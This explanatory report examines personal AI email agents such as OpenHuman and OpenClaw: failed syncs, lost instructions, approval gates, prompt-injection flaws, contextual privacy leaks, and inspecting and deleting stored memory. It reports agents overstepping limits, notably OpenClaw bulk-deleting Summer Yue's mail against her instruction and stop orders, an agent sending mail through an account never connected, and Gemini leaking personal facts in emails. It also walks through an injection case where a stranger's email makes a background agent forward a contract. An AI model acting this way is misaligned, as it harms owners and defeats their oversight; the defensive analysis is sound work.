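The agent's data can also be out of date because the copying has stopped. OpenHuman keeps running after a failed sync, and TinyHumans describes the errors in its May 2026 documentation as "logged and swallowed". The program logs sync activity at debug level, which people normally read only when troubleshooting. The documentation describes no alert to the owner.

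TinyHumans calls a missed sync harmless because the next run picks up where the last one stopped. That is true after an hour without a connection, but not when every run fails for the same reason.

Suppose an owner changes her Google password at noon on Monday, which cancels the agent's refresh token for Gmail. The program records the time of a sync only when it succeeds, so the connection stays due and the program presumably tries again and fails 72 times a day. On Wednesday the client emails to move the meeting. At noon on Friday, after 288 failed attempts, the owner asks whether the client has written. The agent searches a local store that has no Gmail messages after Monday, and may well answer no.

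An empty result looks the same whether nobody wrote or messages were sent but never arrived. The daily limit on requests could cause a shorter gap of the same kind, probably on the busiest days, when the owner is most likely to need recent mail. OpenClaw's heartbeat is similarly ambiguous, because the chat shows nothing after a run with nothing to report, and also shows nothing if the email tool fails and the model doesn't report it.

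This is simple to fix because OpenHuman already stores the time of each connection's last successful sync. The agent could include that time in every answer and refuse to say "no new messages" when the last sync was more than a few hours ago. Owners can test their agent by revoking its access in their Google account settings, sending themselves an email and asking the agent about it an hour later. A safe agent would say that it can't reach Gmail.

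### The deleted emails of February 2026

An agent can also lose an instruction. In the best-known case, OpenClaw deleted the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She described the incident on X on 23 February 2026, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

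Yue's real inbox was too large for the context window, so the program compacted the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary. She says the summary lost her instruction. The agent then began moving old mail to the trash in bulk. Screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing, and that she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept going until she ran to the computer, a Mac mini.

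Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman's article says it deleted the user's entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. The commands in the screenshots target mail from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, so "entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration.

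The explanation also comes from Yue herself, who had doubts about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

Her explanation is plausible, because researchers have since reproduced the failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a simulated inbox and nearly the same instruction, then compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens. They then told the agent to continue, but did not give it permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted at least one afterwards.

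Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 but did not restore the earlier behaviour. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

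The inbox test used one open model, gpt-oss-120b. In wider tests with several summarising methods, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. GPT-5.4-mini alone kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material. A separate program that collected the user's instructions and attached them unchanged to each summary kept more than 90%.

After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and added a rule to its memory against bulk changes to email without approval, according to TechBriefly. A rule in a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session is safer than a sentence in a long chat. But the 13 sessions with deletions after a fresh reminder show that a model can also break a rule it has just been given.

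### Links, dates, rebuilding and live checks

**Links to the original message.** If a summary links to the email behind each claim, the agent can open the email and see that Thursday was only a proposal. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) uses a shopping bill to show why keeping the source matters. Seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 come to $46, but a model had accepted a wrong subtotal for the pens and arrived at $55. When told that the pens were wrong, the model could work out the right total if its notes held the quantities and prices, but not if they held only the $55, because it then had nothing to recalculate from.

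In a test of eight models, half confidently gave the stale answer when the source was missing, while the others declined to answer. When they had to fill in a required field, even the models that had declined entered the wrong value in 72–100% of cases. They never did this when their memory was empty. An agent's calendar tool also has required fields, so it should let the model enter "date unknown".

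The May 2026 version of OpenHuman could support such links, but they help only if the agent follows them, which takes extra tokens and time. Following every link would defeat the purpose of the summaries, but it is reasonable to follow the link for any date, price or promise the agent is about to act on.

Each stored fact should carry the date of the message it came from, so that the agent can say "as of 1 October". Automatic expiry is less reliable because facts go out of date at different speeds: a meeting time can be wrong within the hour, while a birthday never changes. OpenClaw's search halves an entry's weight every thirty days, which is too slow to separate recent entries clearly. If yesterday's email replaced a date sent the day before, the new date has 98% of its original weight and the old one still has 95%.

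Looking for outdated entries whenever new information arrives works better. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this and marks old entries as stale, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score in their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype was good at rejecting questions based on old facts, but on ordinary requests that depended on the new situation, it got only 32% and 43% right in the two kinds of scenario, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

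A general warning is a poor substitute. When Kwon labelled Alice's record as unverified, wrong decisions fell from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not fall with GPT-4o-mini. When he told the models not to trust the record, they refused to decide anything, even when the record was correct.

Rewriting a summary from the original messages removes errors that built up through revision. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested a version of this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, using three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Agents that kept both records of past attempts and rules drawn from those records did worse than agents that kept only the records in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. Agents that wrote new guidance from the records for each task, then discarded it, did better than both in eight of the nine, though some of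 the gaps were small.

The more the agent stores, the more tokens it needs to rebuild its memory. The architect's 600 project messages come to about 120,000 tokens without their quotes, signatures and attachments, so rereading them weekly is practical. Rereading all 50,000 messages in her mailbox in full, at an average of 500 tokens each, would take 25 million tokens. Rebuilding can't remove an error in the records themselves, such as the agent's own email about Thursday. A model that misread an ambiguous message may also misread it again.

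Checking the live account before acting is the best protection against stale data and failed syncs. When Kwon gave three models an up-to-date staff directory alongside the false memory about Alice, none of them wrongly granted a request, and they still approved the legitimate ones. However, the directory was always right in his test.

A live account can contain the agent's own mistakes. If the agent entered a client meeting under the wrong day, say Thursday, checking the calendar will seem to confirm Thursday. The agent needs to check the client's latest message instead, and if that doesn't make the day clear, it should ask the owner before replying to the client.

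## Controlling what the agent sends and does

A wrong meeting date usually does no harm until the agent acts on it by replying to a client or moving an appointment. An approval gate is the part of an agent that holds an action until the user permits it. It works only if it requires approval for the right actions, shows the user enough to judge them, and holds them when the user isn't there to respond.

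### Reading, drafting, sending and irreversible actions

How much permission an action needs depends mainly on whom it affects and whether the owner can undo it.

| Action | Examples | Can the owner undo it? | Reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching mail, checking the calendar | Nothing to undo, though logs may keep the text | Once, when connecting the account |
| Drafting | Saving a reply in the drafts folder, adding a label | Yes | None for each draft |
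| Sending | Email, chat messages, calendar invitations | Only by sending a correction | Approval of the exact text and recipients |
| Irreversible | Permanent deletion, payments, accepting a contract | Rarely | Approval every time, or no access at all |

Some actions are riskier than their names suggest. Creating a calendar entry with a guest sends an invitation, and an edit to a shared document is visible to everyone who has it open. Even opening a web page can send data out, because the address can contain text from the mailbox.

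OpenHuman controls commands on the owner's computer fairly well. *feat(agent): agentic coding runtime* (sanil-23, 2026) describes a system that classifies each command as reading, writing, network access, software installation or destructive. A command with several parts gets the class of its riskiest part, and an unfamiliar command counts as writing. The model can raise the program's risk rating for a command but not lower it. Even at the most permissive of three access levels, the program is meant to ask before network access, installations and destructive commands.

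Judging actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. An agent might read a client's contract, write a summary and email it to someone the owner often writes to. Each step may be fine on its own, but the email could share details the client asked to keep confidential. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links earlier steps to the next one and shows their combined effect.

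The owner also has to know which accounts the agent can reach. GitLab's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* (2026) reproduces a report from a user of Paperclip, a program that manages AI agents. The user had never connected Gmail to Paperclip, but one agent found a Gmail connection the user had made in ChatGPT's settings and sent a real email through it. After the user stopped the workflow, further messages went out to retract the first one.

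### The OpenHuman approval flaw

OpenHuman's approval gate treated every action that began outside a chat as already authorised, according to the public record for CVE-2026-54142, which draws on TinyHumans' advisory. The flaw affects versions before 0.57.13 and has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. It became public on 5 November 2026, the same day as the four flaws in OpenHuman's local core.

Suppose a stranger emails the owner a prompt injection that asks for a client's contract. OpenHuman copies the email at the next twenty-minute tick. A background agent reads it and, if the model follows the injected text, calls the tool that forwards mail through Composio. The gate lets the call through because it doesn't belong to a chat. The tool then sends the contract from the owner's address. The owner sees no approval request and may not have opened the stranger's email.

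The same flaw allowed hostile content in Gmail, Slack or Notion to make the agent post messages, change documents or disclose what it had in memory. The attacker needed no password, and the owner didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked only if the owner had connected at least one service and the model followed the injected text, which models don't always do. The flaw is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

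The gate lets background actions through without approval by design. The contributor sanil-23 explains that in an earlier version, these actions also had to wait for approval. Nobody was there to approve them, so each request waited ten minutes before the program refused it. Gmail events that needed a response filled the logs with expired requests, and automation stalled. sanil-23 therefore limited the gate to live chats and added a test to confirm that background actions went through. A reviewer listed that test among the things that looked good, and the change went into OpenHuman on 26 May 2026.

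The same change set the opposite rule for the tool that installs software. The reviewer had noticed that the tool accepted suspicious package names. The contributor replied that a malicious package can have an ordinary name, so the real safeguard is a person who approves each installation, and blocked the tool from running in the background. This argument applies equally to email, since a harmful message can also look ordinary.

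TinyHumans quickly fixed the flaw in version 0.57.13. The release page for tinyhumansai's *OpenHuman v0.52.25* already listed that version as the latest by early June, so owners had about five months to update before the details appeared. Owners who had updated only to 0.57.5, which fixed the leaks of the core's access token, were still exposed. Version 0.57.13 also fixed CVE-2026-54141 and CVE-2026-54143, which let strangers who could message the agent through certain connected chat services make it run commands on the owner's computer without approval.

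### Permissions while the owner is away

An owner who is chatting with an agent can see a strange reply and stop the agent, but a mistake in a background run can continue until someone happens to notice it. Background runs also read the most text from strangers. Biéchy and colleagues found that agents opened confidential sources more often when told that the user was unavailable. An agent should therefore have fewer permissions in the background than in a chat, but the May version of OpenHuman gave it more.

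The developers did have a problem, because an agent that stops at every unanswered request is of little use overnight. OpenHuman first refused such requests and later allowed them, but it could have held them instead. For example, an agent answering a client at 3 a.m. could save its reply as a draft, attach the email that prompted it, and move on to the next item. The owner could then approve or delete the draft in the morning, which is soon enough for most emails.

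The owner can approve actions in advance, provided the permission is specific. "Send the Friday status report to these two addresses" fixes the recipients, the time and the kind of content, whereas "Answer routine email" leaves the model to choose all three, and a stranger's message can influence those choices.

Other programs have had similar flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail* describes one in AgenticMail, which gives agents their own email addresses. Any outside email to an AgenticMail inbox could resume the owner's session with the coding agent Claude Code, with permission checks turned off. The email's sender, subject and preview went straight into the prompt. Another part of the program did check whether the sender was the owner.

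OpenClaw had two related flaws in April 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-49cg-279w-m73x* (2026) describes one in which an empty list of approvers could count as permission. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes the other, in which output from background work could reach the model as a trusted system message and affect the agent's later actions. A safer program treats an empty approver list, an unknown sender or an unanswered request as a refusal.

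### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent can also send something harmful even when every message it has read is genuine. Suppose a manager emails the agent's owner to ask whether the owner can travel on Tuesday. The agent finds an email about an appointment that morning and replies that she can't travel because she has to be at the fertility clinic. The statement is true, the manager had a good reason to ask, and the owner gave the agent access to both emails. But her employer now has a health detail that she had shared only with the clinic.

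In 2004, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory, contextual integrity, that explains what went wrong. It holds that information should flow only as the setting in which someone shared it allows. As *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises it, what counts as appropriate depends on people's roles, the purpose and the norms of that setting. The clinic can send the appointment to its own laboratory, and the owner may want her insurer to have it for a claim, but neither makes it appropriate to send it to her manager.

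A simple "private" label therefore doesn't solve the problem. A label that blocks every disclosure would prevent the agent from helping with the insurance claim, while one that allows disclosure to known contacts would let the agent share the information with the manager.

**Tests with unsuitable memories.** CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, gives models facts about a user and varies which ones a task needs and which would be inappropriate to share with the recipient. Leading models broke these sharing norms for up to 69% of the facts tested, according to the summary in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. That is the worst rate reported, so it is a poor estimate for a typical model.

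*PersistBench* (2026) covers conversations between users and their own assistants, where memories from one part of life can affect an unrelated task. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it and other benchmarks to test three memory systems and OpenClaw. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-4o-mini, memories leaked into the wrong area of life in 27.0% of cases.

They also found that memories changed how agents used their tools. For example, a note that the owner is impatient might lead the agent to choose a less careful setting for a task at work. Agents without memory made this kind of error in 5.1% of cases on average, and agents with memory in more than 50%. The test cases were built to provoke such errors, so they will be rarer in ordinary use. But they are hard for an owner to catch, because an approval request that reads "run the weekly export" may not show which setting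 the agent picked.

**Filtering for suitability.** Most memory systems choose what to show the model by similarity alone. They turn the request and each stored passage into embeddings, *q* and *v*, and compute

similarity = (*q* · *v*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is highest when the two point in the same direction. The model then receives the *k* passages with the highest scores. The clinic's letter scores well against the manager's question because both concern the owner's plans for Tuesday. Zhang and colleagues define a failure as a memory that makes the top *k* although it isn't suitable for the task.

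Their filter, MemGate, sits between the memory search and the model. A small neural network weakens the parts of each candidate memory's embedding that make it unsuitable for the current request, while leaving the request's own embedding unchanged. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. The agent's score on LoCoMo, the test of personal conversations, rose from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter wasn't simply hiding everything. MemGate takes up only 35.1 megabytes and needs no extra call to a language model.

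A filter on memory search can't remove text that reaches the model another way. OpenClaw loads some memory files in full at the start of a session, and the agent may also open the clinic's letter directly in Gmail. The filter also has to use the request to decide what is suitable, and the request may not make clear who will read the answer.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking the audience before any memory enters the context. This makes sense because the CIMemories results suggest that models don't reliably withhold what they have already read.

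Owners can prevent many of these disclosures by instructing the agent to give the answer without the reason, as in "She isn't available on Tuesday." This may also suit people's sense of privacy. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation mattered more than the recipient's trustworthiness in judging whether a disclosure was appropriate. Instructions can fail, so mail that draws on medical, legal or financial messages should still go to the owner as a draft.

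### How people respond to frequent requests

Asking the owner to approve everything takes a lot of time, although it looks like the safest policy. If an agent handles 200 items a day and the owner spends ten seconds on each, approval takes about 33 minutes a day, or roughly 200 hours a year.

Ten seconds is also too short to check an item properly. A 500-token item has about 375 words, which most people take around a minute and a half to read. Reading all 200 would take about five hours, longer than many people would need to handle the mail themselves. If only one of the 200 actions is wrong, an owner who approves everything without looking is right 99.5% of the time, so she comes to see checking as pointless.

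Some users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Incident reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

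OpenAI saw similar habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that frustrated users switched to a mode with no enforced limits, or approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

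A long record of approvals is weak evidence that the owner trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. An agent that learns from such a record to ask less often may be learning from clicks the owner barely thought about.

An "always allow" button, which stops repeated requests for approval, can approve much more than the action on the screen. In PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, approving one harmless command to list files also approved every later command in that run. GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026) classes this as a security flaw because the program recorded only the tool's name, not what the tool was doing.

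In May 2026, OpenHuman added an "Always allow" button that also works by tool name and keeps its list of approved tools after a restart. *feat(approval): consolidate on ApprovalGate + persistent "Always allow" list* (sanil-23, 2026) explains that the program's hard prohibitions still apply and that owners can remove tools from the list in the settings. The prohibitions help protect forbidden folders, but approving an email tool once may approve it for every recipient. A safer button would approve one tool for one recipient, and the approval would expire.

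**Clearer approval requests.** An OWASP (2026) conference talk warns that an approval screen can show a clean summary while hiding the full parameters, the source data and the effects. To approve an email, the owner needs to see the exact text, every recipient including anyone copied, any attachments, and the message that prompted the reply, not just "Reply to client about meeting." *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the owner could recover from the action, and asking for stronger confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

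**A second model as reviewer.** Trębacz and colleagues describe a way to send users fewer approval requests without switching off review. A separate model checks each action that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, and the other three went to the user. At ten seconds per request, this would cut the user's review time from two hours to half a minute.

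The reviewer also makes mistakes, and OpenAI says it should not be treated as a guarantee. In constructed tests, it refused 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, but only 90.3% of those in which the agent was overeager, such as sending data or deleting something without being asked. The tests involved coding, where most of the work happens inside a sandbox. A sandbox can't contain a mail agent's messages in the same way, because a message has an effect only once it is sent.

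### Five ways to limit actions

Suppose 160 of an agent's 200 daily actions read or label messages, 32 write drafts, seven send messages and one makes a payment. If the owner approves only the riskier actions, the seven messages and the payment, she reviews eight requests. Spending 30 seconds on each takes her four minutes, whereas approving all 200 actions at 10 seconds each would take about 33 minutes.

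| Control | Owner's time that day | What it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 33 minutes | In theory, any visible mistake | The owner stops reading |
| Approving by risk | 4 minutes | Wrong recipients, unwanted payments | A wrongly classified action gets no check |
| Spending or sending limits | None, unless the agent reaches a limit | Large losses and mass mailings | One harmful message fits within the limit |
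| Delayed sending | Up to 4 minutes, at a time she chooses | Mistakes she notices soon afterwards | No help if she doesn't look |
| Fixed rules outside the model | None after setup | Actions she never wants | Can't judge what an allowed message contains |

**Limits** work best for money. A cap of €50 a day limits losses to €1,500 over 30 days, even if the owner never checks her statement. Google lets Gemini's users set a hard spending cap, and designs Gemini to ask for confirmation or advance approval before it buys anything. Users can set routine steps, such as adding an item to a grocery basket, to "Always allow". That setting is sensible for a basket because adding an item doesn't buy it.

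Limiting how many messages an agent can send is a weaker control. A limit of ten a day would stop it from writing to everyone in the address book, but not from forwarding a contract, which takes only one message. Limiting who the agent can write to protects more, though even that would not have protected the owner whose manager learned about the clinic.

**Delayed sending** gives the owner a chance to cancel a message. If she checks the outbox every two hours and messages arrive at random times, a 30-minute delay lets her see about a quarter of them before they go out. A two-hour delay lets her see all of them during the day, but a message written at midnight would still go out at 2 a.m. The delay should pause overnight, or messages written in the background should wait until she approves them.

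**Fixed rules** are the firmest of the five because ordinary software enforces them, whatever the model outputs. An instruction in a chat is much less reliable, as the deletion of Summer Yue's email showed. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Kelly quotes, Claude Code can lose a limit stated in conversation when it shortens the transcript, so users who need "a hard guarantee" should add a deny rule instead.

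A token broker can enforce such rules. O'Leary explains that a business using Composio can disable individual tools, so an agent without permission to delete can't do so however the model words its request. If Composio offers drafting and sending as separate tools, the app maker can also allow drafting but not sending, which Gmail's scopes can't do. The Gmail token would still allow sending, but an agent that has access only through Composio couldn't use it to send mail.

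Composio doesn't provide the approval step. "Human approval is yours to build," O'Leary tells app makers. Most OpenHuman users depend on TinyHumans for the tool settings and the approval step.

Rules have to cover every way the agent could reach the same result. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. OpenHuman stops an agent that repeats exactly the same forbidden call, but this safeguard doesn't apply when the agent tries a different call. An owner who blocks the email tool should check whether the agent can also send mail through the browser, a command on the computer or a calendar invitation.

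The owner of an agent that syncs overnight could reasonably start by letting background runs only read and draft. She would approve the full text of each message, cap payments, and either disable permanent deletion at the broker or leave it out of the token's scope. If some kinds of message have needed no changes after a month, she can let the agent send those to named recipients without her approval.

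She should also test the gate with nobody in the chat, because OpenHuman's gate worked correctly whenever someone was there. She can schedule a background job that sends a harmless message to her second address, then close the chat window. If the message arrives without her approval, the gate doesn't cover background work.

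## Inspecting, correcting and deleting stored data

An agent that can only read and draft still adds to its store every day, and after a few months its owner may have little idea what the store contains. The owner can ask the agent or, if the program allows it, read the store directly, but neither method shows everything in it.

### Reading what the agent holds

OpenHuman's Markdown files make its store unusually easy to read. As of May 2026, each summary file listed the identifiers of its sources and the period it covered. The desktop app also shows how many sources and chunks the store holds, the dates of the oldest and newest, and a chart of syncing activity over time.

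Any one file is easy to open, but reviewing all of them can take a long time. At a minute and a half per 500-token email, reading a mailbox of 50,000 messages would take about 1,250 hours. Even the architect's 600 project messages would take about 15 hours.

An owner can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of stored facts against the original emails. If all 100 facts in a sample match, the error rate for the whole store is probably below 3%. In a store of 10,000 facts, that could still mean up to 300 errors, and the sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular one. A better way to find damaging entries is to search for sensitive details, such as the name of an illness, a child or an employer.

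Commercial assistants usually offer a much shorter memory page. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (June 2026), ChatGPT writes a "memory summary" that users can read and correct, and can list the sources it used to personalise an answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details and that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

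Activity logs record what an agent did, such as which tool it ran and when. A log can show whether the agent opened a letter from a clinic, but not everything the agent has stored about the owner's health. If the log includes the letter's text, that copy also has to be deleted.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether memory pages match what assistants can recall. In June and July 2026, they audited free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, in about 3,800 sessions. They invented two users with 83 personal attributes each, from phone numbers to surgery dates, and chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess.

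In ordinary chats, the invented users mentioned these facts while asking for help with a task, and never asked the assistant to remember them. In a second set of chats, they pasted text, such as an email, containing phrases like "remember this".

The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the assistant's persistent memory. They read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared at least once in any of these checks. The table converts their percentages for ordinary chats into numbers of attributes.

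| Assistant | On the memory page | After the general question | After specific questions | In any of the three ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

Jarin and colleagues found that specific questions revealed, on average, 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the memory pages did, a gap they summarise as about 20%. Across all three methods, they found that the assistants had stored an average of 49% of the attributes. The memory pages showed an average of 21%, so a user who relied on the page would have missed more than half of the stored attributes.

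The general question also produced an incomplete list. Claude named five attributes in response, but 21 when asked about them one by one.

Pasted text made the assistants store more attributes, from 33 to 54 for Copilot and from 26 to 39 for Claude. Ordinary emails often contain "please remember", so an agent that reads mail may also store more.

The researchers then also deleted the persistent memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. Their leakage rate is the share of responses that gave the correct value, not the share of attributes leaked.

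| Assistant | Specific questions, before deleting memory | Specific questions, after | Average of all tests after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | 15.4% |

The first two columns of figures cover ordinary chats. The last column also includes the accounts with pasted text and indirect questions, such as a request for help with a task that needs the fact. All five assistants leaked something after deletion, including facts about health and relationships.

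After deletion, Copilot still gave the right value in response to specific questions 23.8% of the time on accounts with ordinary chats, but only 1.9% on accounts with pasted text. Deletion may have failed or run late on some accounts, in which case neither figure is typical.

The 48-hour wait may also have been too short. OpenAI says that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and it allows itself up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats after a user turns that feature off. The audit therefore can't distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. In either case, a user who sees an empty memory page the next day could wrongly conclude that the data is gone.

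Gemini was the only one of the five that sent emails on its own during the experiments. The researchers gave it full access to its memory, on accounts with pasted text, and counted a leak when an email contained a fact that nobody had mentioned in that session. The leakage rate to an outside recipient was 31.9%. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and treatment after a miscarriage. The researchers designed the test to show that such leaks can happen, so 31.9% is not an estimate for everyday email.

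The researchers could only query these hosted services from outside. The owner of a local store can search the disk directly and find any deleted rows that remain, but can't inspect what TinyHumans, Composio or a model provider has kept.

The email result is relevant to any agent that has both memory and a sending tool, wherever it stores the memory. A local agent's answer to "What do you know about me?" is probably incomplete too, because it retrieves only a few passages for each question.

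### The source of the 96% figure

Jarin and colleagues also cite a finding that users did not initiate 96% of ChatGPT's memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports this finding from an analysis of 2,050 memory entries in the chat histories of 80 volunteers. Dash, Wu and colleagues searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing such a request.

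The 96% therefore means that the software found no such request. A user who wrote "keep this in mind" might have wanted ChatGPT to save the fact, but the software would not have counted that as a request. OpenAI's rules also allow ChatGPT to save useful details unasked, so the figure doesn't show a malfunction. It is more worrying that 7% of the entries contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health data, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked.

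*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that over 95% of memory entries were saved without an explicit request. Its method for detecting requests allowed for misspellings and several languages but still relied on matching words, so both studies could miss the same kinds of request. It also found that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. An owner who mentions one bad week of sleep may later find "has insomnia" in memory.

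With background sync, the share would be close to 100% by design, because the owner approves an account once and never chooses individual messages.

### Correcting an entry

TinyHumans says that an owner who finds a mistake can fix the file, and the next retrieval will be correct. That holds only if the agent retrieves that file. If the same mistake, such as Friday instead of Thursday, appears in the inbox summary, the client's summary and the daily digest, the owner has to fix all three. The owner should start with the lowest summary that contains the mistake, because the program may build new summaries from that one.

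If the client's own email gives the wrong day, it is better to leave the copy alone and add a dated note in `wiki/notes`, because changing the copy would make it look as though the client had written something else. The store will contain both dates, so the note should state which is correct and why.

Editing OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` by hand can stop the agent from automatically loading its long-term notes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, as of late 2026, the program keeps a fingerprint of the file so that it can detect changes it did not make itself. If the owner corrects even one date in a text editor, the fingerprint no longer matches. The next time the agent writes to the file, the program marks it as untrusted and no longer loads it automatically. No message appears in the chat, but running `openclaw doctor` shows whether this has happened.

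ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it less likely to bring the information up, but does not delete the original chat, file or email.

### Pausing, disconnecting, revoking and deleting

An owner who wants to stop an agent from accessing their mailbox can do four different things, and programs don't always label them clearly. For example, OpenHuman's May 2026 documentation uses "revoke" to mean disconnecting an account inside the app.

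| Act | Does copying stop? | Can the token still open the account? | What happens to existing copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the sync | Yes, until the owner resumes it | Yes | They stay |
| Disconnecting in the agent | Yes | Possibly | They stay in OpenHuman, though some programs offer to delete them |
| Revoking access at the service | Yes | No, although an access token may work until it expires | They stay |
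| Deleting the copies | No | Yes | They go, as far as the deletion reaches |

Pausing memory is useful during a clean-up, but it doesn't delete stored data. Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?* warns that turning memory off leaves stored memories in place, and that users who want them deleted should clear them before turning it off.

**Disconnecting** an account leaves OpenHuman's chunks in place "because they're yours", according to OpenHuman. That suits someone who is changing jobs and wants an archive, but not someone who no longer trusts the agent. ChatGPT similarly keeps chats, saved files and saved memories, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. The contacts app Clay has a better design. According to its *How do I remove an integration?*, owners choose whether to keep or delete an account's data when they disconnect it.

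**Revoking** cancels the permission at Google or another service. When an app deletes a connection, Composio stops using the token. It asks the service to revoke the token only if the app has turned on `revoke_on_delete`, according to Composio's *Delete a connected account*. The token may therefore remain valid after the connection disappears from the agent's list.

An app can also revoke first and delete afterwards, which Composio's *New Endpoint* (2026) recommends for credentials that must stop working at the service. The app has to check Composio's reply to the revocation request, which lists the tokens Composio managed to cancel, because some services let outside software cancel only one of the two tokens, or neither. EmailEngine, a program that connects apps to mailboxes, has a stricter option that deletes an account only after the service has confirmed the revocation (EmailEngine, *Remove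 account*).

An OpenHuman user doesn't choose these settings, because TinyHumans' program sends the request. The dependable way to remove the agent's access is to delete it from the list of connected apps in the Google account, where it may appear under Composio's name. The owner should do the same for every connected service.

If a user deletes copies while the sync is still running, the program may fetch the same messages again. The safest way to stop using an agent is to pause the sync, revoke the agent's access at each service, disconnect the services in the agent, and then delete the copies.

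### What deleting one email has to reach

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines a correct deletion as one that removes a message and everything the model derived from it. In OpenHuman, the client's email about Thursday could leave all of these behind:

- a row in the database and a Markdown file, even if the scoring step dropped the chunk;
- its score, its embedding and its entries in the index of people and projects;
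- a summary of the inbox, higher summaries built from that one, a summary about the client and a daily digest;
- text in saved chats where the agent quoted it;
- copies in backups and in the logs of outside companies, including Composio's, which can last a year.

Most items on the list are texts a program wrote about the email, so a search for the email's own wording may not find them. Many such texts can build up. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns, or about one for every three.

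The same work describes copies that remain in the database after deletion. When a program deletes a row, the database may only mark the space as free, leaving the text in the file until something overwrites it. Mem0 version 2.2.1 also writes the old text of a deleted memory to a history table.

Most research systems do not track which summaries and embeddings were made from a memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that systems usually lower an old memory's weight so that it comes up less often, but a relevant query can still retrieve it. Where users can delete a memory directly, the summaries and embeddings made from it remain.

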